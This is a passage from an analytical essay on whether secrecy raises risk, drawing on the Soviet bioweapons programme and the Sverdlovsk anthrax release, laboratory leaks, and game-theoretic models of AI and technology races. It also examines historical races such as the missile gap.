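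Oak Ridge and Chernobyl are good evidence that keeping operators ignorant of a hazard makes an accident more likely. They show in some detail how this happens, and the mechanism does not depend on how the cases were selected. The evidence that secret programmes as a whole have more accidents than open ones is much weaker, because the American naval programme did well and the Soviet navy did badly under similar secrecy.

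A better test would compare secret and open programmes that used similar reactors in the same country and the same years. It would count near misses as well as disasters, since the worst accidents are too rare to reveal a difference between programmes. Records of near misses could have helped Chernobyl's operators, but secret programmes have usually classified theirs.

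## What secret biological weapons programmes show

The Soviet Union had to hide the existence of its biological weapons programme, because from 1975 the programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention. By contrast, it hid the faults in its nuclear reactors but not the fact that it had them.

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was giving up biological weapons, and then destroyed its stockpiles. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, then negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States. They dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it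 signed the treaty.

### A weapons programme inside a drug industry

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production sites, plus a test range on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some of the sites, and others belonged to Biopreparat, a new organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. This cover was convincing because Biopreparat did do much of that medical work. The Federation of American Scientists describes a staff divided about evenly between developing weapons and working on cures, and estimates that the whole programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that Western governments did not learn the programme's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

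Few people inside the Soviet government knew much about the programme either. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that it was kept more secret than even nuclear weapons, which were legal. When the expansion was under discussion, probably only a handful of General Staff officers had heard of it. Biopreparat's own managers were not cleared to know how the military meant to use their work.

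Mikhail Gorbachev knew that an illegal programme existed. American and British leaders pressed him or his foreign minister to close it as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991, but he repeatedly denied to them that it existed. According to Leitenberg, military officials also habitually lied to Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but Russian officials later returned to denying that it had ever existed.

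Zilinskas's account of how the expansion won approval resembles what Kantrowitz wrote about politics in secret projects. By the late 1960s the older programme was producing so little that the military considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetics, a field that Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed. He reportedly said that the leadership would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, probably argued that the Americans had merely moved their weapons work into companies and universities. Almost nobody involved had the information to contradict him. The account is partly conjecture because the documents remain secret, but it suggests that secrecy helped a bad argument succeed.

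### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people in the Urals, had a military microbiology centre called Compound 19. In April 1979, people in the south of the city began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock and does not spread from person to person. People can catch it through the skin, from infected meat, or by breathing in the bacteria's spores, which causes the most lethal form.

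News of the outbreak had reached the West by early 1980. The United States accused the Soviet Union of making biological weapons and said an explosion at the base had killed hundreds. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. In 1988, two of the physicians who had managed the outbreak presented this explanation in the United States. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues thought it plausible but wanted more evidence. The Soviet account had fooled capable outsiders for a while, as the Soviet report on Chernobyl had in 1986.

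Meselson could begin a study in the city only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate their families, along with gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes. The lead pathologist, Faina Abramova, had hidden her notes from the KGB. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with survivors and bereaved families to find out where each patient had been in the days before falling ill.

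The pattern of cases became clear when *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where victims had been during the day. Home addresses alone were confusing because many victims lived in other districts. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace were both known, 57 had probably spent their days in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and another three lived there.

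The cases of five army reservists who neither lived nor worked in the area helped the team date the release to Monday 2 April. The men had attended classes at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began that morning and the men went home each evening, so they must have breathed in the spores in the daytime that week. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Airport records showed that between the start of the classes and that first illness, the wind had blown along the strip only on 2 April. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

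Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April. Their figures differ from both governments' accounts.

| Account | Cause | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet physicians, 1988 | Infected meat | 96 | 64 |
| US government, early 1980s | Explosion at the military base | Not given | Hundreds |
| Meselson and colleagues, 1994 | Airborne spores from Compound 19 | At least 77 | At least 66 |

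The count of 66 deaths includes the 68 people on the compensation list, except for three whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and adds one unidentified man whose autopsy did. Later papers sometimes get these details wrong. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) dates the release to 3 or 4 April, which does not fit the wind records, and attributes the count to Soviet reports.

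*The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (Guillemin, 2002) explains why hundreds of deaths are unlikely. If hundreds had died, the pathologist's hidden notes and the section of the cemetery set aside for victims would have shown more cases. Russia offered pensions to victims' families in 1992, which gave them a reason to come forward, but only four new families had done so by 1993.

### Safety inside the fence

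The 1994 study did not establish why the spores escaped. Dhawan and colleagues repeat an account in which someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machinery ran for hours without one. They also report that workers had earlier complained about airborne spores, clogged filters and neglected maintenance.

If this is right, the cause was ordinary negligence that some of the staff had already noticed. Civilian laboratories neglect maintenance too, but the staff of a secret weapons plant could not complain to a journalist or a civilian inspector. Their managers also had less to fear from a leak than the neighbours did, because the people who worked with anthrax had been vaccinated and the neighbours had not.

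In an earlier accident, in 1937, the deputy director of a Soviet biological weapons institute unknowingly caught plague during an experiment and travelled to Moscow to report on his progress. He infected two other people, and all three died. Zilinskas credits the local health authorities with preventing a wider outbreak. In response, the government moved the institute to an island, which protected Moscow but did not in itself make the experiments safer.

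### Nine days without a diagnosis

The evidence that secrecy delayed treatment in Sverdlovsk is much stronger. Hospital doctors became alarmed on 7 and 8 April, when apparently healthy workers started dying suddenly. They did not know what the disease was, and some staff stayed at home, fearing it was contagious. Abramova recognised anthrax during an autopsy on 10 April, and a laboratory confirmed it the next day, nine days after the release.

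The case list that Meselson and colleagues published shows how much those days mattered. It dates 62 of the 66 deaths, and 41 of those 62 came after 11 April. At least 27 of the people who died did not fall ill until 12 April or later. If the base had warned the city on 3 April, doctors could have started giving antibiotics to everyone in the strip before the first recorded patient had symptoms.

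This would not have saved everyone. Spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks, so people would have had to take the drugs for a long time, but doctors in 1979 thought anthrax killed within days of exposure.

The false explanation also misdirected the public health effort. Officials burned uninspected meat at roadblocks, police shot stray dogs, and posters warned people about sick animals. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, but most people who had breathed the same air did not live with a patient. Guillemin judges the response thorough and well organised but too late for most victims.

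A warning would have revealed that Compound 19 handled large amounts of anthrax, which the Soviet government was trying to hide, but it need not have revealed how to make a weapon. Selective secrecy is much harder when the people running a project cannot admit what they are doing. Even so, officials at the base could have told doctors in 1979 to treat patients for anthrax. They could have given the excuse they used later, that they had been developing a vaccine, which the treaty allows.

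### Smallpox on the Aral Sea

In 1971, eight years before the Sverdlovsk release, ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three of them died. The Soviet Union had eliminated endemic smallpox in 1936 and last recorded an imported outbreak in 1961. International rules required it to report the new cases to the World Health Organization, but it did not. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) includes a translation of the secret official report.

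The first patient was a scientist on a research ship, who passed the virus to her brother in Aralsk. The report suggested that she caught it ashore at another port or that it came overland from Afghanistan, where smallpox still circulated. Bakyt Atshabar, the Kazakh scientist who supplied the report, finds the overland route less plausible because nobody detected cases in the Soviet republics along the way. He thinks the most likely source was a weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island.

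The best evidence that a weapons test caused the Aralsk outbreak comes from Pyotr Burgasov, a retired general. RFE/RL reported that he told a Moscow newspaper that a smallpox test had caused deaths in Aralsk after a research boat came within 15 kilometres of the island, closer than the rules allowed. Burgasov's reliability is open to question because he had also helped to present the story about infected meat in Sverdlovsk, but this time his account embarrassed his own side. Rigdon and Fricker, in *Smallpox Aralsk Incident*, call the evidence for a weapons test circumstantial, which seems fair. The failure to report the outbreak does not settle the matter, because Soviet officials often concealed epidemics unrelated to weapons.

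Alan Zelicoff, a physician who analysed the outbreak for Tucker and Zilinskas, also suspected that the strain could partly resist the vaccine. He was 90% confident of this, according to Relias Media's *Is fear of airborne smallpox behind the federal government's desire*, which is a strong claim to base on ten cases.

If a test did cause the outbreak, secrecy may have contributed by giving the ship's crew a rule about distance without a reason to take it seriously. Feynman had objected to giving staff at Oak Ridge rules of that kind. The medical response worked well in Aralsk, unlike in Sverdlovsk. Doctors knew they were dealing with smallpox and stopped it with quarantine and mass vaccination. Secrecy mainly kept the information from foreigners, including the World Health Organization, which was trying to eradicate smallpox and needed to know where the virus still was.

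### An accident that needed no weapons programme

In 1977, H1N1 influenza, which had disappeared among humans twenty years earlier, returned in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Influenza viruses change constantly as they pass between people, but this one was closely related to strains from 1949 and 1950, so it had probably been in a freezer since then. It mostly caused mild illness in people under 21, because many older people had some immunity from earlier exposure. Estimates of deaths vary widely.

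Dhawan and colleagues think the most likely cause was an accident connected with vaccine research. Many samples of the virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, a common feature of weakened vaccine strains, and laboratories were working on such vaccines at the time. An outbreak of swine influenza at an American army base in 1976 had given them a reason to revive old H1N1 samples. Nobody has identified the laboratory or vaccine trial responsible, and Chinese and Soviet virologists denied there had been an accident.

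A laboratory accident can cause a large outbreak without a weapons programme. Vaccine researchers working with an ordinary human virus could have started a worldwide outbreak, whereas the anthrax from Compound 19 could not spread between people. In 1995, an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease carried by mosquitoes, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300, over four times the documented death toll in Sverdlovsk. The virus matched one that a local laboratory used in diagnostic tests, and many investigators concluded that it had probably escaped from there.

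Western scientists avoided discussing a laboratory origin for the influenza because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese colleagues during the Cold War, so weapons secrecy was not needed to keep people quiet in this case either. That explanation became widely accepted only in 2009 and 2010.

Openness helps people react once something has gone wrong. In April 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. It paralysed 164 people and killed ten, but the company's product was off the market by 27 April, about two weeks after vaccinations began. Openness had not prevented the accident, even though a Swedish scientist, Sven Gard, had presented research showing that the method for killing the virus was unreliable. The vaccine's inventor did not make the changes Gard proposed. Commercial confidentiality also hid a smaller accident with another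 company's vaccine.

Dhawan and colleagues list 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people in the wider community. Like Chernov's collection of disasters, the list cannot show whether secrecy makes accidents more likely.

### Suspicion between states

Soviet officials seem to have doubted that the United States had given up its biological weapons, even though journalists watched it destroy them. In 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing and that their country therefore had to have one too. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officials knew the American programme had ended but did not necessarily tell the people below them.

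The United States had made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they had a double agent claim that a secret American weapons programme had survived. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the deception ended by midyear.

*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, a false belief about American weapons may have led the Soviet Union to massively expand its anthrax production. But in 2014, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception behind this belief had not affected the decision to break the treaty. Both could be true, since a government that had already decided to cheat might still have made more anthrax because it thought its rival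 was doing so. Leitenberg found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he saw, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

A sudden stop in publishing can also look suspicious. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A foreign analyst could reason the same way about a country whose scientists suddenly stop publishing on a dangerous disease.

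Silence is weaker evidence of a hidden weapons programme when innocent countries are often silent too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst initially puts the chance of a hidden programme at 10%. If 90% of countries with such a programme would go silent, and 30% of those without one, the silence raises the chance to 25%. If 80% of innocent countries would go silent because they routinely classify defensive research, it rises only to 11%. Routine secrecy therefore makes silence less alarming, but it also makes a real weapons programme easier to hide.

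Publishing did not reassure the Soviet Union either. In 1970 an American army journal printed a doctor's speculation about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have had official approval, and Zilinskas thinks the Soviet military assumed this one did too. American publications also gave the Soviet programme practical help. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design that had become public.

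### The argument for classified biodefence

In September 2001, American journalists revealed several secret US biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment and grown harmless bacteria in it, to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. Another agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to test the American vaccine against it. The government had not mentioned these projects in the annual declarations exchanged by members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Weeks before the projects were revealed, it had rejected a proposed system for checking compliance with the treaty.

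Officials regarded this work as defensive because it was meant to find out what an attacker could do, so that the country could prepare vaccines, detectors and treatments. On this view, nobody can test a defence without studying the weapon it has to stop, and publishing the results would reveal to an attacker which defences fail. The Soviet programme strengthens the argument, because a country that had trusted the treaty would have been unprepared for weapons that existed.

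In *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, Giordano and DiEuliis (2025) of the US National Defense University accept that transparency about research that gives pathogens new abilities is critical for scientific progress and public safety. But they warn that adversaries could exploit openly published findings, and that a ban in one country would not stop others. They want an outside body to monitor the risks and an international register of what each project produces.

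A foreign government can see the bomblet but not the intention behind it. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes a wide grey area between the defensive work the treaty permits and the offensive work it forbids. It presents projects that explore a pathogen's potential as a weapon as less credibly defensive than preparations such as disease surveillance. Americans would presumably have been alarmed to discover a Russian laboratory secretly doing the same things. The projects' defenders have a good reason to hide which vaccines fail, but that reason does not justify hiding that a project exists or who supervises it.

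An appeal printed in 1988 with Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* urged the United States and the Soviet Union to open their declared biodefence laboratories to each other's scientists. Some Soviet sites later opened in a similar way. American and European programmes paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry laboratories to civilian work, and the accompanying visits satisfied foreign governments that the work was legitimate. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to foreign visitors, and in 2014 the United States was still questioning whether Russia complied with the treaty.

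## Whether hiding capabilities from rivals makes a race more dangerous

A government that cannot observe a rival's programme has to guess how advanced it is, as the Soviet Union did with American germ weapons. If it overestimates the rival, it may rush. But a government that knows its rival's progress may also rush if the rival is close behind. In two formal models that compare these dangers, hiding capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

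### Teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first advanced AI, though they thought the model could apply to other technology races. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the technology first, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

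Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity. At *e* = 0 they do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is large, a team can seldom make up for low capability by dropping its precautions.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given its rivals' choices. With two teams, the outcome depends on what they know.

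Suppose first that neither team knows any capability, even its own. Both choose the same safety level and have an even chance of winning. If *e* = 1, µ = 2 and both start at complete safety, a team that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about five percentage points, which adds 0.05 to its expected payoff. But in the half of races that it would have won anyway, it now has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. It gains nothing by reducing safety, so the risk is zero.

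If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks. They seldom win, so they lose little by making a win more dangerous, whereas a strong team expects to win and has to live with the result. If safety is proportional to capability (*s* = *kc*), a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − *k*) more capable. This raises its expected payoff by about ε*ekc*/((1 − *k*)µ), while the added danger in races it would have won anyway lowers its expected payoff by ε*c*/µ. The two effects balance when *k* = 1/(1 + *e*), so at *e* = 1 a team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds of µ, or 1.33 when µ = 2. Its safety therefore averages 0.67, and the risk of disaster is 33%.

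If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose *e* = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2. The weaker team would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to a rival's victory because that is worth nothing to it. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, because the other team could then win only by dropping every precaution. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At µ = 2, three-quarters of races have a lead of less than 1, and the average risk over all possible leads is 42%.

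The table adds a second example with less enmity and a narrower range of capabilities, and then repeats it with five teams.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% | 67% |

Hiding capabilities from rivals reduces the risk in the first example and increases it in the others. The second example halves both *e* and µ. When everyone knows everything, the leader sets its safety level by dividing its lead by *e*, so the change leaves the risk at 42%. A team that knows only its own capability divides that capability by 1 + *e* instead. Halving µ halves its capability, but 1 + *e* falls only from 2 to 1.5, so the team chooses less safety than before.

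In the model, hiding capabilities lowers the risk when capability matters a great deal. At *e* = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% if two teams know only their own capabilities and 9.7% if they also know each other's. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from a weak winner, which requires both teams to be weak. That happens much less often than two teams being close in capability, which is the source of danger when capabilities are public.

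A project can hardly avoid learning about its own progress, even if it can hide that progress from rivals, so the safest row of the table is of little use to someone deciding what to keep secret. The choice is between the lower two rows. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it secret otherwise.

### When luck also decides the winner

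In that model the team with the highest *c* − *s* always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. The state with the higher *c* − *s* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race and the lead is the gap between the two states' *c* − *s*. At *m* = 0 each state has a 50% chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leading state's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the older model.

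A race is usually safer when luck plays a larger part, because cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. Luck reduces the danger most when the states know each other's capabilities. Two evenly matched states have a strong reason to cut corners only if a tiny advantage will probably decide the race, so they quickly become more careful as *m* falls and small advantages matter less. A weak state that cannot see its rival's capabilities is already gambling, and it changes its behaviour more slowly. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore safer than private knowledge unless small leads are decisive.

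In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, with *e* = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer below about *m* = 6 and more dangerous above it. The difference vanishes again as *m* keeps rising, because when luck plays no part, the older formulas give a risk of about 49% in both cases.

Even without luck, public knowledge is more dangerous only if µ is large enough. The published article and the August 2023 preprint both give the condition as µ > [(*e* + 1)³ + *e*²]/3*e*, but the cube should be a square. When µ is at least *e* + 1, the risk with two teams is (*e* + 1)²/3µ² if capabilities are private and *e*/µ − *e*²/3µ² if they are public. The risk is therefore larger with public capabilities when µ > [(*e* + 1)² + *e*²]/3*e*.

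The difference matters at *e* = 1 and µ = 2. The printed condition requires µ to be more than 3 for private knowledge to be safer, so it implies that public knowledge is safer here. But the risk is 42% with public knowledge and 33% with private. The error doesn't change the main result, but someone relying on the printed formula would sometimes recommend disclosure when secrecy is safer in the model.

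Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low early in a project, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. That would favour letting rivals see early progress and hiding later progress. Bostrom similarly suggested that a project could start open and become closed when it mattered. But Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that *m* is hard to measure, and a government that wants to hide its work can always say that the race has reached its last stage.

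They also found that, whatever the states know, the race is more dangerous if the loser's work can cause a disaster too. This assumption is probably more realistic for pathogens, since a laboratory that comes second can still have a leak.

### What the models leave out

Both models cover hiding capabilities from rivals, but neither covers hiding safety evidence from reviewers. Each team in the models chooses its safety level and knows exactly what it is, so a reviewer would have no unknown flaws to find. A real project with the cherished errors that Kantrowitz described might believe its safety level was 0.99 when it was 0.7. Even where keeping test scores from a competitor reduces risk in the models, that result is no reason to keep a safety case from independent examiners.

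The models also fix each team's capability in advance, so secrecy cannot slow a rival down, though the lead-time argument depends on that effect. The teams also cannot make treaties or learn to trust each other. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach by interfering with trust.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously decide how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research. Each firm paces because it expects the other to start racing if it goes faster.

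Secrecy weakens this threat. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can race unnoticed during that time and build a lasting lead before its rival responds.

In an invented example, a year of racing raises a firm's profits by roughly 20% and cuts its rival's by roughly 10%, safety research advances at half the racing speed, and firms discount future profits at 15% a year. If getting ahead of safety research carries a risk of disaster of about 6% a year, the firms can sustain pacing only when the delay is no longer than 2.1 years. The limit rises to 4.7 years at a 7% risk and 8.2 years at 8%. At 10% or more, the firms can sustain pacing however long the delay. Below 5%, they cannot sustain it at any delay, because the profits from racing outweigh the danger to them.

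Openness about capabilities therefore makes restraint possible in more cases but does not guarantee it. With any delay, both firms racing is also a stable outcome, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

A firm may need to know whether its rival has stopped, as well as how capable it is. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms that stop cannot start again. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster is certain, since neither can count on the other to follow in time if it stops. But faster news can also do harm when each firm thinks the other might never stop. Each then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Very fast news solves this problem because a firm that stops can expect a rational rival to follow almost at once.

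Hiding capabilities while disclosing dangers is also difficult, because a warning can reveal progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders but also revealed to competitors that such a model existed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses a simpler case in which a laboratory proves that a danger exists without revealing anything else. Because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, a rival may still infer that it is falling behind and speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, and they stay silent more often.

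In Ding's model, rewarding laboratories for warnings also makes rivals accelerate more often. Over a wide range, doubling the reward doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so accelerations quadruple. However, if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to reduce an accident risk that it shares, its voluntary warnings still lower that risk on balance, because it would not otherwise accept a faster rival.

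### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs because they feared that Germany would build one first. They had good reason to fear this because, according to Ord, German officials had held a secret meeting on nuclear fission that April and started a secret project in the war office immediately afterwards.

In June 1942, however, the German leadership decided against a large atomic bomb programme. It expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. Haydn Belfield concludes in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that the United States was racing against nobody. Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

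Most of the American work took place after Germany had dropped out of the race. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before it fully committed itself and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Fear of Germany does not explain the timing of this increase, since that fear already existed in 1939. British scientists had meanwhile figured out how a uranium bomb could work and sent their report to Washington, where the head of the American committee filed it without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade the American government that a bomb was feasible.

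Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the Manhattan Project as a case of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the government could see what its spending would produce. Their evidence that safety suffered is weaker. They cite the decision to go ahead with the first test despite Teller's fear of igniting the atmosphere, but the project's physicists had already examined that danger and rejected it.

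Knowing the truth about Germany might not have slowed the project. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb, and he resigned. According to Belfield, officials threatened to deport him if he revealed his reasons, which suggests that they thought the news might persuade others to leave. But one of Belfield's readers replied that the other scientists at Los Alamos, who stayed, had the same information. Belfield agreed that stopping such a project is probably harder than not starting it.

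The models do not capture this, because each team chooses its safety level once and nobody becomes attached to a project. They also leave out how openness could have backfired. If German leaders had known the scale of the secret American project in 1942, they might have reversed their decision.

The harm also differs from the one in the models, which is an accident during the race. Belfield's concern is that the race brought nuclear weapons into the world earlier, perhaps by a decade. Without it, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when governments might have found it easier to agree on international control. Belfield acknowledges that this is speculation. Another reader objected that the scientists look foolish only in hindsight, since a Nazi government with the only atomic bombs was a real possibility in 1939. Belfield accepts that they were arguably right to start,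 given what they knew.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first missile able to reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force and the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have several hundred of these long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, and possibly by 1959. American planners feared it could then destroy most US bombers in a surprise attack.

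The missile gap did not exist. According to Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, American intelligence found in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all at a single site. The United States had about forty. Ellsberg was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He later wrote that his security clearances had been his "undoing", because secret estimates had convinced him and his colleagues that the Soviet Union was ahead.

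Secrecy on both sides contributed to the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles. The Soviet Union hid how few missiles it had, so Khrushchev's boast was hard to disprove. In the United States, the Army and Navy doubted the Air Force's figures, but the public could not compare the evidence. The government classified the corrected estimate above Top Secret, but an official named Roswell Gilpatric disclosed American superiority soon afterward, in a speech that October.

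Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its true capabilities. That is plausible, but Khrushchev had reasons not to share them. He wanted the influence that came from seeming strong, and if he had admitted to having four missiles, the Americans would have known they could attack with little fear of a missile strike in return.

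The case also fits their model badly. In the model, a state that knows only that it is weak takes risks because its unseen rival may also be weak. But American planners had a definite, mistaken belief that their rival was far ahead. In the model, a state that believed this would see little point in cutting corners, yet the United States hurried. Both models also assume that states know the true range of a rival's possible capabilities, so a lie like Khrushchev's could not fool them.

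The preprint and the published article explain Soviet behaviour differently. In the preprint, Soviet leaders built slowly because they knew they were ahead, whereas in the published article they bluffed in the hope that the Americans would give up. Both countries had tested long-range missiles by the end of 1958, so they were mainly competing over how many to build rather than racing to invent them. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish that kind of competition from the races they set out to model.

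Correcting the mistake did not end the build-up. The United States went from about forty of these missiles in 1961 to more than a thousand by 1965, so it built most of them after its government knew there was no gap. Belfield thinks Gilpatric's speech may even have made things worse by humiliating Khrushchev and so contributing to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. Moynihan linked the same crisis to the Bay of Pigs, and it is hard to say how much either mattered. If Belfield is right, though, openness about a large capability gap led to a more dangerous confrontation, which is the opposite of what happens in the models.

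### Sputnik and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first satellite to show how openness can start a race between close rivals. Each superpower knew the other was working on a satellite, but American officials underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower sped up a delayed American project, but its launch attempt failed that December. The United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958.

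This fits the model better than the missile gap does, because the two sides really were close and the launch made that obvious. But in the model the leader also cuts corners, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give no evidence that the Soviet Union did. A failed satellite launch is also far less serious than a global disaster.

Showing a rival one impressive success and hiding everything else can be worse than showing everything or nothing, because the rival may imagine that much more is hidden. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had powerful rockets but did not show how many missiles it was building, and that uncertainty did more harm than the proof itself. A month later, the secret Gaither Report warned Eisenhower of a missile gap.

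OpenAI reacted to even less information in 2026. Ding recounts that the company began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

South Africa is the main example of secrecy preventing a race. It secretly pursued nuclear weapons from 1971, completed its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, before dismantling them. It never tested one publicly. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this secrecy kept rivals from responding with their own programmes and kept the international reaction moderate.

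A simpler explanation is that South Africa had nobody to race. The superpowers already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so six more gave them no reason to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless classify the case as one with a small gap between the competitors. The secrecy was also incomplete, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa. If secrecy did keep other governments from reacting, it also protected the programme from pressure to stop. Neither superpower wanted South Africa to have nuclear weapons, and disclosure in the 1970s might have prevented it from building any.

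These cases cannot show how often secrecy leads governments to imagine races. Belfield chose the German bomb and the missile gap as cautionary tales and told a critical reader that they were not meant to establish a pattern. In a similar case, American intelligence in the mid-1950s expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union produced only 93 of the main type, and those could not reach the continental United States. But Soviet secrecy also led the Americans to underestimate their rival. They expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build its first atomic bomb, and it took four.

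## Whether secrecy keeps dangerous knowledge from spreading

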